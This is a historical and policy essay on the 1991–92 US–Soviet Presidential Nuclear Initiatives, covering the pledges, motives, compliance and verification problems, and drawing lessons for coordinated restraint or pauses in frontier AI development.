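# Coordinated Unilateral Restraint Without a Treaty: The 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives and Frontier AI

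## What is coordinated unilateral restraint, and how does it differ from a treaty?

On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. On 5 October, the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced cuts on television that matched most of Bush's and in places went further. The two governments signed no agreement, and neither gave the other a right to inspect.

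Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, made further promises in January 1992. Together, all these promises are called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, or the 1991 initiatives for short. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* estimates that they led both sides to withdraw perhaps 17,000 weapons from service, and calls these the deepest cuts in nuclear arsenals up to that time. The figure is uncertain because Moscow never published how many such weapons it had at the start.

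Each of these announcements was a reciprocal unilateral pledge, meaning a promise of restraint that one side makes and begins to carry out on its own while inviting a rival to take comparable steps. The pledge is unilateral because each government chooses its own cuts without needing permission, and reciprocal because each hopes the other will respond in kind. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill use a wider term, "unilateral initiatives", which includes steps a state takes without necessarily demanding anything back. The 1991 initiatives are one of their three historical cases.

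Bush and Gorbachev coordinated only a little. Bush sent Gorbachev an outline and telephoned him on the day of the speech, and Gorbachev telephoned Bush about an hour before his own broadcast. The calls gave each leader a chance to react but no time to bargain over terms.

### Four ways for rivals to limit themselves

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Bush and Gorbachev signed two months before Bush's speech, shows what the ordinary treaty route involves. It took "a nearly decade-long effort", according to the message to the US Senate held by The American Presidency Project. The Senate then had to consent to ratification, and the treaty entered into force only in December 1994. In return, each side got detailed limits, agreed ways to check them and terms for withdrawal. A party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject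 had jeopardized its supreme interests (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

Governments can also negotiate a shared text that has no legal force. In 2022 the G20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". This declaration was a political commitment, which is a government's public promise that is not binding in international law. The 1991 initiatives were political commitments too, but nobody negotiated their wording.

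A state may also hold back for its own reasons and ask for nothing in return. The United States got rid of its last nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles in 2010. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, firmly states that this was not a response to Gorbachev's 1991 proposal that both sides scrap all their naval tactical weapons.

| Form of restraint | Who must consent? | Do the sides negotiate terms? | Do they agree on checking? | How does a party leave? |
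|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | Every party's government, and usually its legislature | Yes | Often, as in START | Under the exit clause, usually with notice |
| Negotiated political commitment | The governments that join | Yes | Sometimes | By a change of policy; no legal duty to give notice |
| Reciprocal unilateral pledges | Each government, for its own pledge only | No | Usually not | By a change of policy; no legal duty to give notice |
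| Restraint with no invitation to match it | The acting government alone | No | No | By a change of policy |

A conditional pledge, which takes effect only if others join, belongs in neither of the last two rows because the side making it does not restrain itself until the others agree. Gorbachev's offers on naval weapons and on moving the nuclear arms of frontline air units into central storage were both conditional. Koch thinks the Soviet leadership probably expected both to fail. The American measures of 1991 were mostly unconditional. The United States was ready to make its own cuts whatever the Soviet Union did, and needed Soviet cooperation only for the talks it proposed and for a new treaty on missiles with multiple warheads.

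These categories overlap. George H. W. Bush's package of unilateral cuts included the treaty proposal that became START II. In 2002, George W. Bush's administration wanted parallel cuts in strategic weapons without a formal agreement, but accepted the Treaty of Moscow because Russia insisted on a treaty. Corin judges it very short on substance and close to the 1991 model in everything except its name and legal status. A treaty can therefore be legally binding while providing little verification.

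### What legal force adds

The difference between a binding promise and a political one is easy to overrate. No court can make a nuclear power keep its weapons in storage. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to START, before that treaty expired. Finke assumes that the great powers would comply with a future AI treaty mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. Breaking a televised promise would also do some of that damage.

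Still, the law changes what a departing state has to do. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a party cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. For a political commitment, the presumption is reversed. Either government could have dropped its 1991 pledges without telling the other, as Corin points out, and no law stopped it from developing a new tactical weapon that the pledges did not list. The parties can also come to disagree about whether a promise still exists. Koch reports that both governments seemed to regard the initiatives as firm political commitments in 1991 and 1992, and that several Russian officials have since denied any continuing obligation.

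States often choose coordinated unilateral restraint, the weaker form, because they cannot conclude a treaty. Kühn and Williams (2024) argue in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* that partisanship in Congress has made it much harder for American presidents to conclude formal agreements and keep them. They want the United States to try informal measures with China, by joint or unilateral declaration, and give the 1991 initiatives as an example. They also cite research which finds that powerful states tend to favour informal arrangements because these constrain them less. A weaker rival therefore has some reason to be wary when a powerful state proposes one.

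### Weapons, checking and time

A tactical nuclear weapon is one meant for battlefield or naval use, such as an artillery shell, a short-range missile warhead or a depth bomb. Strategic weapons are long-range weapons that each side could use to strike the other's homeland, carried by intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers. The two kinds differ more in purpose than in design, and the American and Soviet militaries understood that purpose differently. According to Corin, American planners wanted tactical weapons to offset the Soviet bloc's larger conventional forces in Europe, in a nuclear war that might stay limited. Soviet planners expected any nuclear use to end in all-out war and planned to fire both kinds together. START covered strategic weapons, but no treaty limited tactical ones, and none does today.

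Part of the reason is that small weapons are hard to count. Verification means agreed procedures, such as inspections and data exchange, for checking whether a side keeps its promise. National technical means are a state's own methods of watching another state from outside without needing its consent, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Satellites can find a missile silo or a submarine in port, but they can't show how many nuclear shells are in a bunker. Bidgood and Revill note that under unilateral measures the rival can typically rely only on national technical means, although the acting state may choose to demonstrate its compliance. After renouncing biological weapons in 1969, for instance, the United States invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility.

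How much a failure to verify a pledge matters depends on two intervals. Detection lag is the time between a side breaking its pledge and its rival finding out. Breakout time is the time a side would need, after abandoning its pledge, to reach the capability it had promised not to develop. Cheating gains little if the rival can detect it and respond within the breakout time, but if the detection lag is longer than the breakout time, the rival is already behind when it learns of the breach.

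A rival must also believe the first promise before it will consider making its own. A costly signal can help persuade it. This is an action that shows good intentions because a side with bad intentions would lose too much by taking it. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, some officials in Washington dismissed the moratorium as empty talk because they believed he had just finished a round of testing and was giving up nothing.

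### From warheads to AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train an AI model. A pause is a temporary halt to a defined kind of AI development, such as training above a set level of compute. As Finke observes, a cap on compute would not stop progress entirely, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained within the cap.

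Finke's list of the fears behind the case for slowing down includes AI systems that act on their own and escape human control, possibly causing human extinction; engineered pandemics and other catastrophic misuse; military AI that upsets mutual deterrence; and mass unemployment. People who worry only about jobs may want very different limits from those who worry about extinction, which is one obstacle to any agreement. Broad limits would also forgo real benefits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, but suggests that channelling development may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do.

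Some people want the option of a halt without wanting to use it now. *The Closing Window* (2026) defines the aim as ensuring that major governments would still be able to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. Under the regime it describes, governments would set thresholds for training compute, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres. They would also restrict research that could undermine the limits, but people could keep using existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would keep restrictions in place until the danger had passed. It suggests that one possible test could be a record of several years' success in alignment, the work of making AI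 systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

All of this assumes that governments have already agreed. Finke imagines a text signed by China and every member of NATO. Governments are some way from that, and the usual reason for not starting alone is that a rival won't follow. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September 2026. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes the remark in an article and argues that it would be more foolish not to test whether China is willing to talk.

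*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a more careful version of Bessent's objection. In its game-theoretic model of the United States and China, a country that holds back alone is exposed to the other's progress, but both are better off if both hold back. The second result depends on the payoffs the model assumes, chiefly that mutual restraint lowers both the risk of catastrophe and development costs without reducing either side's share of strategic control. Even then, the arrangement lasts only while each country has time to answer a secret advance by the other. That time shrinks because computing power keeps growing even when everyone honours the pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up with the frozen frontier (its "breakout time", in weapons terms).

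Bush rejected the advice to negotiate first, arguing that talks on short-range weapons "would only perpetuate these systems, while we engage in lengthy negotiations" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). Acting at once avoided the delay and let each side choose cuts that suited its own forces. But Bush also gave up the chance to trade his cuts for binding Soviet ones. He had to accept whatever Moscow chose to do, and could verify only what American intelligence could see. He could accept these terms because he was willing to make most of the cuts even if the Soviets did not reciprocate.

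A government that stopped training frontier models would give up something it still wanted. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so the United States could lose that lead if it halted alone for much longer than that. Waiting for a treaty is also risky if the models that worry people arrive before one is signed. The question is therefore what a state or company gains and loses by acting before an agreement exists.

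## What did Washington and Moscow pledge in 1991 and 1992, and why?

On 18 August 1991, Soviet hardliners confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea, and the next day declared that they had taken power. The coup collapsed within three days, but while it lasted, American officials could not tell whether Gorbachev, the plotters or the Soviet General Staff controlled the country's nuclear weapons. Corin reports that US intelligence picked up "anomalies" in the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operated the long-range missiles.

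Bush was on holiday at Kennebunkport, Maine, when he told aides to begin drafting a disarmament proposal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011). The idea seems to have been his own. In October, Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, told Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev that Bush had raised it with Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, after the coup failed. Yakovlev recorded this in *Main Content of the Conversation* (1991). As a diplomat, Bartholomew had reasons to credit his president, but the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* gave much the same account at the time.

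### Three weeks of drafting

On 5 September, Bush discussed the Soviet Union with the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defence officials, and asked for new nuclear proposals. The fullest history of what followed is the case study by Koch, who handled defence policy and arms control on the council's staff under Bush. A small group on the Joint Staff, the officers who serve the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote the first draft. The civilian staff of the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, then revised it and added to the list of American cuts an explicit challenge to the Soviet Union to take comparable steps.

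In his *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (1992), Bush recalled that he had "challenged the Soviet leadership to go down the same road with us".

Most of the ideas were old. Scowcroft had wanted to get rid of nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had asked his staff to study the usefulness of tactical nuclear weapons, and they recommended scrapping the nuclear artillery shells as expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete. Cheney, the Army and Paul Wolfowitz, who ran Cheney's policy staff, strongly opposed scrapping them. Yet the September package cut deeper than Powell or Scowcroft had urged, and by early October the Los Angeles Times (1991) was calling Cheney its key architect. The coup may have changed Cheney's mind, or Bush's instruction may have ended the argument. Both may be true, but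 the second seems more likely to me than that the whole office suddenly changed its mind.

The drafting took about three weeks, while START took almost a decade. The comparison is a little unfair to START, whose negotiators had to agree on limits, counting rules and inspections with an adversary, while Bush's officials had to agree only with one another, about weapons they had been arguing over for years.

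They also worked in secret. Selected heads of government and NATO's secretary general received letters on the morning of 27 September, as Koch recounts in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*. Bush then telephoned the leaders of France, Britain and Germany, as well as Gorbachev and Yeltsin.

The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991) contains the American notes of Bush's call to Gorbachev. Gorbachev had already shown Bush's letter to his defence and foreign ministries. He asked Bush to confirm that "you are doing this unilaterally, and you call on us to consider our steps", and Bush did. Gorbachev replied that his answer was positive, but only in principle, because so much needed clarifying. They agreed that Bush would tell viewers that night that Gorbachev had not had time to study the plan but that he expected a favourable response.

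Gorbachev offered to go on the Soviet evening news straight after the speech. Bush explained that he had moved the speech to 8 p.m. in Washington, which was 3 a.m. in Moscow, so that more Americans would be watching. He admitted that he did not know where Yeltsin was, and asked Gorbachev to tell Yeltsin that the White House had tried to call if it failed to reach him.

The Soviet government took its first step on 30 September, when it announced that it had lowered the alert status of its bombers. Gorbachev gave his full reply on 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech. Amy Woolf, a nuclear specialist at the Congressional Research Service, thought he might have assembled the whole list of pledges in that time.

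### The two packages

Bush ordered the destruction of about 1,300 nuclear artillery shells and 850 warheads for the Lance, a short-range battlefield missile, according to Stars and Stripes (1991), the newspaper of the US armed forces. About 1,000 of the shells and 700 of the warheads were overseas, mostly in Europe, with a few in Korea. That leaves about 450 shells and warheads already in the United States, which Koch rounds to 400. The Navy was to bring all its tactical nuclear weapons ashore, destroy about half of them and store the rest.

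American officials knew much less about what Gorbachev was giving up. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), a secret November memorandum, put the Soviet stock at between 7,500 and 15,000 tactical warheads, spread over 146 storage sites. The Soviet quantities in the table are its estimates.

| Weapons | What Bush announced on 27 September | What he asked of the Soviet Union | What Gorbachev answered on 5 October |
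|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all of them, about 2,150 | Destroy all of its own | Destroy all: 1,500 to 3,000 shells and 2,500 to 6,000 missile warheads |
| Nuclear land mines | None left to destroy | Destroy all | Destroy all, 50 to 200 |
| Warheads for air defence missiles | None left to destroy | Destroy all | Move to central storage and destroy some |
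| Tactical weapons on ships and attack submarines, and for land-based naval aircraft | Remove all, destroy about half and store the rest | Do the same | Remove 1,300 to 2,800, store them and destroy some; scrap all naval tactical weapons if the United States would |
| Bombs and missiles for air force tactical aircraft | Keep them | Nothing | Put those of frontline units, 2,000 to 3,500, in central storage if the United States would |
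| Strategic bombers and mobile missiles | Take all bombers off alert | Keep mobile missiles in their bases | Take bombers off alert and store their weapons; keep rail-mobile missiles in their bases |
| Land-based strategic missiles awaiting retirement | Take 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert | Do the same | Take 503 missiles off alert |
| New strategic weapons | Cancel two mobile missile programmes and a new short-range missile for bombers | Stop developing land-based missiles with several warheads | Cancel a small mobile missile and a new short-range missile for bombers; build no more rail launchers |
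| Existing land-based missiles with several warheads | Negotiate a ban | Negotiate a ban | No direct answer |
| Strategic warheads overall | Nothing beyond START | Nothing beyond START | Keep 5,000 after seven years, where START allowed 6,000 |

Gorbachev pledged to give up more weapons than Bush did. Analysts calculated that his unconditional steps would destroy between 4,000 and 9,000 warheads, more than half the Soviet tactical stock. Even the low figure is nearly twice the number of ground weapons that Bush gave up. Including the weapons going into storage, Gorbachev's pledges covered almost three quarters of the Soviet tactical stock. He did not define "central storage", and the two governments later disagreed about what he had promised.

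Both leaders also limited their pledges. Bush said the United States would keep its air-delivered nuclear weapons in Europe, which NATO regarded as essential. His naval pledge applied only under normal circumstances, and the stored weapons could return to the fleet in a crisis. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Records on The President's Nuclear Initiative (PNI)* calls this an implicit reservation, but Bush was fairly open about it in the speech.

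### Requests and refusals

Of Bush's steps, only the multiple-warhead ban and the talks on nuclear safety and missile defence depended on Moscow, although he attached requests to many of the others. For instance, he asked the Soviets to keep their mobile missiles in their bases, but he would stand the bombers down whether or not they did.

Bartholomew led a delegation to Moscow to find out what Gorbachev's reply meant in practice. According to the Soviet minutes of the first day, *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991), taken by the diplomat M.V. Berdennikov, Bartholomew said he only wanted to understand the measures each side was taking unilaterally and did not want to negotiate over them. But he promised to inform the Soviet side regularly about the schedule and procedures for destroying the American weapons, and said he assumed the Soviets would do the same.

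Alexei Obukhov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, pressed Bartholomew on Gorbachev's two conditional offers. Bartholomew answered that the United States chose its naval weapons based on its needs worldwide, so it would not tie decisions about them to the Soviet Navy's. He personally found the idea of storing frontline air units' weapons intriguing but expected little enthusiasm from the Pentagon. Obukhov argued that it was logical to treat air weapons like land and sea weapons, but the Americans refused because those aircraft had a role in Europe.

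Gorbachev had made requests of his own, and they fared no better. Though the United States had issued the challenge, it accepted few in return. Gorbachev had announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests in the hope that others would join. According to the next day's minutes, *Record of the Main Content of the Consultations* (1991), Stephen Hadley of the Defense Department replied that the United States would need a modest testing programme for as long as it had nuclear weapons. Hadley also declined to promise that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first, and said only that it would study a joint end to the production of bomb material.

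The Soviet generals were just as unmoved by Bush's proposed ban on land-based missiles with several warheads. American strategists thought these missiles dangerous because one incoming warhead could destroy many at once, which gave the owner a reason to fire early in a crisis. General Fyodor Ladygin replied that the two strategic arsenals had roughly equal numbers of warheads but were built differently. The Soviet Union kept a large share of its warheads on land, while the United States had twice as many as the Soviets on submarines and three times as many on bombers. If both sides gave up only their land-based multiple-warhead missiles, Ladygin said, the United States would end up with a two-to-one lead overall, and his country would have to pay for new weapons to close the gap.

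The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Analysis of Soviet President Gorbachev's Responses to President Bush's Initiatives* (1991) records that the American delegation found the Soviet reaction uniformly negative. It also notes that Gorbachev had quickly agreed to several strategic measures that would have "minimal impact" on Soviet capabilities and daily operations. The multiple-warhead ban, which would have had a large impact, had to wait for START II, a treaty that Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993 but that never entered into force.

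### The second round

The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of December. On 28 January 1992, in his State of the Union address, Bush announced further cuts, almost entirely in strategic programmes. The United States would stop buying B-2 bombers after the twentieth, make no more Peacekeeper missiles or new warheads for its submarine missiles, and end production of its advanced cruise missile. He also offered terms for the multiple-warhead ban. If the former Soviet republics gave up all their land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the United States would scrap its Peacekeepers, reduce each Minuteman missile to one warhead and cut the warheads on its submarine missiles by about a third. This partly answered Ladygin's complaint, because it made American weapons at sea negotiable for the first time.

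Yeltsin spoke the next day. He took over Gorbachev's commitments on behalf of Russia and made some of them more specific. Where Gorbachev had said that "some" weapons would go, Yeltsin promised to eliminate a third of the tactical weapons for ships and submarines, half the warheads for air defence missiles and half the tactical weapons for aircraft. Like Gorbachev, he offered to put the other aircraft weapons into central storage if the United States did the same, and the United States again did not accept. Yeltsin also ended production of the existing types of long-range nuclear cruise missile for aircraft and ships, and offered to destroy all the sea-launched ones.

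### Why Bush acted

Bush and his advisers worried more about theft and disorder than about attack. Tactical warheads were small and numerous, and many were in distant parts of the Soviet Union, which was breaking up. American officials feared that a dictator or terrorist group might get some of them, or that a republic might keep the ones on its soil. Bartholomew told Yakovlev that he had warned Ukrainian and Kazakh officials, politely but plainly, that the United States did not want several new nuclear powers. The proposed ban on multiple-warhead missiles also served this purpose. Corin reports that American officials said privately that it would help remove strategic missiles from Ukraine and Kazakhstan, since all the ones based there carried several warheads.

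The danger looks smaller in hindsight, because the Soviet military had already withdrawn its tactical weapons from every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan in 1990 and early 1991. Soviet generals shared Bush's worry and had acted on it before he did. But Ukraine and Belarus held most of the storage sites outside Russia, so many weapons still had to be moved.

The weapons had also lost most of their use. The United States had put nuclear shells and Lance missiles in Germany to stop a Soviet armoured invasion. By 1991 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and Soviet forces were withdrawing eastwards, beyond the range of American ground-launched tactical weapons. Those weapons, if fired from western Germany, would have landed in Germany or in Czechoslovakia, which had just thrown out its communist government, so allied governments wanted them removed. Accurate conventional munitions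 could do much of what the nuclear shells were meant to do, and Powell thought keeping nuclear artillery was a waste of money.

NATO's supreme commander, General John Galvin, endorsed the decision, saying it matched the alliance's shift from preparing for "massive confrontation" to managing crises. So Bush was giving up weapons his senior commanders could spare, rather than making a sacrifice to look sincere. That makes the cuts a poor example of a costly signal, though they were valuable to Gorbachev for other reasons.

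### Why Gorbachev answered

The Director of Central Intelligence's analysts doubted that Gorbachev's motives were mainly military. They thought he needed to give Bush a generous reply and shared the worry about warheads in the republics. Soviet leaders had made nuclear security a top priority even before Bush spoke. In his speech, Bush gave them an argument for keeping every warhead under central command and treated Gorbachev as the man in charge when few people in the Soviet Union still did.

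The quarrel with the republics may also explain why Gorbachev promised to destroy all the shells and short-range missile warheads rather than only some. The leaders of Ukraine and Kazakhstan had made clear that they resented the idea of Russia acquiring all the Soviet warheads. Handing the weapons over was easier to accept if they were going to be destroyed. The analysts who inferred this offered it as a possibility. It fits with the fact that the Soviet team that met Bartholomew included officials from Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

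Economic pressure also played a part. In *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, a brief of 31 October 1991, the National Intelligence Officer for Strategic Programs (1991) concluded that economic and political problems now outweighed the interests of the Soviet military and defence industry in decisions about strategic cuts. Gorbachev could also match Bush's steps without humiliation, because he had wanted some of them for years. Historians at the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, point out that the steps took up proposals he had made long before.

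### Would it have happened anyway?

Corin sets out the case, made by some critics, that both governments would have scrapped these weapons without any initiative. The United States had already retired its nuclear land mines, its ground-launched cruise missiles and several short-range and anti-submarine rockets before September 1991. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament and an arms control specialist, said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons covered by the pledges would have become obsolete and that Russia would have dismantled them in any case.

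George Lewis and Andrea Gabbitas, writing for the Atlantic Council in 1999, argued that Bush's main purpose was to draw out Soviet cuts and that announcing a change in the American posture was secondary. Their argument differs from Arbatov's, although people often group the two. If Lewis and Gabbitas are right, the United States may have given up little through its own cuts, and the speech could still have changed what the Soviet Union did. Arbatov denies that the speech changed anything important.

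The critics are mostly right about the strategic missiles. START already required the United States to retire the 450 Minuteman IIs, so Bush only sped up their retirement. Gorbachev's 503 missiles included some that the Soviet Union had already deactivated, according to the National Intelligence Officer's brief, a copy of which is held by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified files. Soviet officials told the Americans that 126 of the oldest missiles were already off alert. Gorbachev also took credit for removing from service three missile submarines that the navy had been dismantling for some time.

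The case is much weaker for the ground weapons. Powell's plan to scrap nuclear artillery had been blocked within his own government, and nothing suggests that it was about to succeed before the coup. The Soviet Union also had a reason to keep its ground-launched weapons. It had far more of them than NATO, and the Director of Central Intelligence's analysts believed that it had hoped to trade this lead for cuts in Western nuclear-capable aircraft. The analysts also judged that, without Bush's speech, Soviet leaders would almost certainly have held out the prospect of talks with the United States as one more argument for keeping the weapons under central control. The prospect of talks would have been a reason to keep the warheads for the time being, so that they could be traded.

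Not all the weapons were near the end of their lives, either. The Soviet army had been disbanding units with old Scud and FROG missiles, but it had not removed any of its newer SS-21 launchers from active units, and Gorbachev's promise covered their nuclear warheads too. The launchers could also fire conventional warheads, so their continued service does not refute Arbatov, but "obsolete" is a poor description of the whole class.

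Timing also mattered. The United States removed its tactical weapons from South Korea by the end of 1991, and its ground weapons from Europe and naval weapons from the fleet by the middle of 1992. The last Soviet tactical weapons left Ukraine and Belarus in the spring of 1992. Treaty negotiations begun in the autumn of 1991 would have lost one of their two parties within three months, when the Soviet Union dissolved. Arbatov's claim, as Corin reports it, includes no date. Dismantling the warheads some time in the next decade would not have addressed worries about who would control them that winter.

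Weapon totals fell sharply, but they can't show how much of the drop the initiatives caused, because they also reflect any cuts that would have happened without the speeches. Young (2016), in *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*, notes that the whole American stockpile shrank from 21,392 weapons to 10,979 in the early 1990s, and credits the initiatives with most of the drop. Joshua Handler of Princeton University, whose figures Corin uses, estimated that American tactical weapons fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and Soviet and then Russian ones from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. The low end of Handler's starting range for the Soviet Union is the high end of the 1991 American intelligence estimate, so the size of the Soviet reduction is uncertain.

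I think the initiatives made the cuts to ground weapons more complete and faster, probably by years. They also removed weapons from ships, where both navies might well have kept them. They did little to strategic forces beyond what START was already going to do.

### The conditions that made it possible

Bush and Gorbachev had several advantages that rivals seldom enjoy together:

- They feared the same thing. A stolen Soviet warhead threatened Moscow at least as much as Washington, so each side gained from its own restraint as well as from the other's.
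- The weapons had little military value by then, so Bush could afford to go first.
- Each side could survive being cheated. A single American Trident submarine, which the initiatives left alone, could destroy the Soviet Union's 50 largest cities within half an hour. A few hundred hidden artillery shells would not have changed that.
- Treaties already covered more dangerous weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors had been watching each other's missiles being destroyed since 1988. START, with its own inspections, was two months old. Officials on both sides knew one another and knew the procedures, and Obukhov referred to the INF rules on the first day of the October talks.
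- The two presidents commanded the forces concerned. Bush did not need a vote in the Senate to bring shells home, and no private owner could refuse to hand them over.
- Refusal would have been expensive for Gorbachev. Cheney said in early October that Soviet cuts were "an important prerequisite" for continued large-scale American aid.

These conditions did not matter equally. The multiple-warhead ban offers a rough test, because nearly all the circumstances were the same, including the leaders, the week, the need for aid, the inspectors and the fear about Ukraine. But the Soviet generals still valued those missiles and refused to give them up.

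## Were the pledges kept, and could anyone check?

The United States finished its withdrawals in mid-1992 but took until 2003 to destroy the weapons Bush had promised to destroy. According to Nikolai Sokov and William Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (2018), Washington had planned to finish by 1998 but postponed the date twice, apparently because money was short and it could dismantle only a limited number of warheads a year. Russia's main complaint about American tactical weapons concerns the bombs the United States keeps in Europe, which Bush had openly said he would keep.

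Even the American record is hard to check from outside, although the United States has a freedom of information law. Bush's pledge covered 850 Lance warheads, but government documents cited by Corin show that the United States had dismantled 1,170 by the autumn of 1997. The other 320 may have left service before the speech. Estimates of the total tactical stockpile also conflict. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* puts it below 1,000 by the mid-1990s, while Joshua Handler counted 1,670 weapons in 2001.

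Moscow's side of the exchange began well. At a conference in Alma-Ata on 21 December 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to send all the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons on their soil to Russia by 1 July 1992, and all three did. This was the result Bush had wanted most, and it was also the best-witnessed part of the record, because three other governments had to hand over the weapons.

### What Russia reported

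After that, outsiders depended on what Moscow chose to tell them. Russia and NATO began exchanging figures in 1997, but shared only the percentage each side had cut, and they stopped after the Kosovo war of 1999.

In 2000, at a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Russian delegation reported that it had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives. In April 2004, at a preparatory meeting for the next review, Russia said that implementation was "almost complete", that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent, and that a lack of money and technical capacity was delaying the rest. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the first meant only that Russia was on course.

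Six months later, a foreign ministry spokesman described the initiatives as a "goodwill" gesture rather than an obligation. Russia no longer considered itself bound, but it apparently went on destroying warheads. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, head of the 12th Main Directorate, which looks after the defence ministry's nuclear weapons, said that Russia had finished eliminating its ground-launched warheads. He also said that Russia's 75 percent cut exceeded the 64 percent Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised.

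Sokov and Potter point out that, if Verkhovtsev was right, Russia completed its pledges two or three years after disowning them. A sense of obligation can't have been the main reason for the work. The army probably had little use for most of these weapons, and old warheads are costly and risky to keep.

In February 2018 Russia's foreign ministry changed its tone again. Replying to a new American nuclear strategy, it said the initiatives were not legally binding but "remain fully relevant for us today". Writing that October, Sokov and Potter saw no obvious reason for the statement, which Russia had not repeated.

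Russia's current position is clearer on new limits than on the old pledges. It has refused American proposals to negotiate over tactical nuclear weapons, which it says offset the stronger conventional forces of the United States and NATO, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In December 2024 President Vladimir Putin told his defence officials that it was important to keep Russia's tactical nuclear forces "on constant alert". He did not say whether he meant the warheads or only the missiles and aircraft that would carry them.

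### The dispute over central storage

Gorbachev did not define "central storage". The Americans took it to mean depots far from the bases where the ships, aircraft and missile launchers were. The Russians meant any depot under the 12th Main Directorate, and many of these were on military bases, including naval bases for ships that could carry the weapons.

On the American reading, a crew would have to move warheads a long way before using them, and satellites might detect the trains or trucks. The Russian reading allowed a warhead to be in a bunker a short drive from the pier. A separate organisation still guarded the warheads, so a ship's captain could not simply take one. That would have helped against theft, Bush's main worry in 1991, but it was much less useful for warning the United States that Moscow had decided to rearm its fleet. In 2007 Verkhovtsev said that Russia no longer kept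 tactical weapons on its ships and submarines but could put them back if necessary, a right Bush had also reserved for the United States.

The ambiguity also made later Russian statements hard to judge. In May 2005 Russia announced that all its tactical weapons were at "central storage facilities of the Ministry of Defense", which could have been true in the Russian sense but not the American one. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, an annual survey by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Russia now has about 40 permanent nuclear storage sites, of which only about 10 are national-level central depots (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2026).

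### The missing starting number

The second drafting failure was that Yeltsin stated his cuts as fractions, but neither he nor Gorbachev said how many weapons there were. Most outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 run from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. The table applies Russia's 75 percent cut to both ends of that range. Its last column shows how large the cut would have been if Russia still had roughly 5,000 weapons in the early 2000s, as Sokov and Potter think it may have.

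| Soviet tactical weapons in 1991 | Removed by a 75% cut | Left after a 75% cut | Cut needed to reach 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 58% |
| 21,700 | 16,275 | 5,425 | 77% |

The last column matters most. Verkhovtsev said that the pledges required a cut of 64 percent. With 5,000 weapons left, Russia would have fallen short of that cut if it had started with 12,000, and comfortably exceeded it if it had started with 21,700. So even a foreign government that knew exactly how many weapons Russia had left might not have been able to tell whether it had kept its pledges.

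The same problem arises within each class. In 1991, American intelligence estimated that Gorbachev's pledge covered between 1,300 and 2,800 Soviet naval weapons, so destroying a third of them could have meant destroying anywhere from about 430 to about 930 warheads.

### How many weapons went?

This uncertainty also explains most of the disagreement over what the initiatives achieved. Corin writes that they took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service, while Sokov and Potter say at least 25,000. In Handler's figures, which Corin uses, the American tactical stockpile fell by 5,495 weapons between 1991 and 2001. If the Soviet Union started with 15,000 weapons, its stockpile fell by 11,410 over the same period, for a combined reduction of 16,905. If it started with 21,700, the combined reduction was 23,605.

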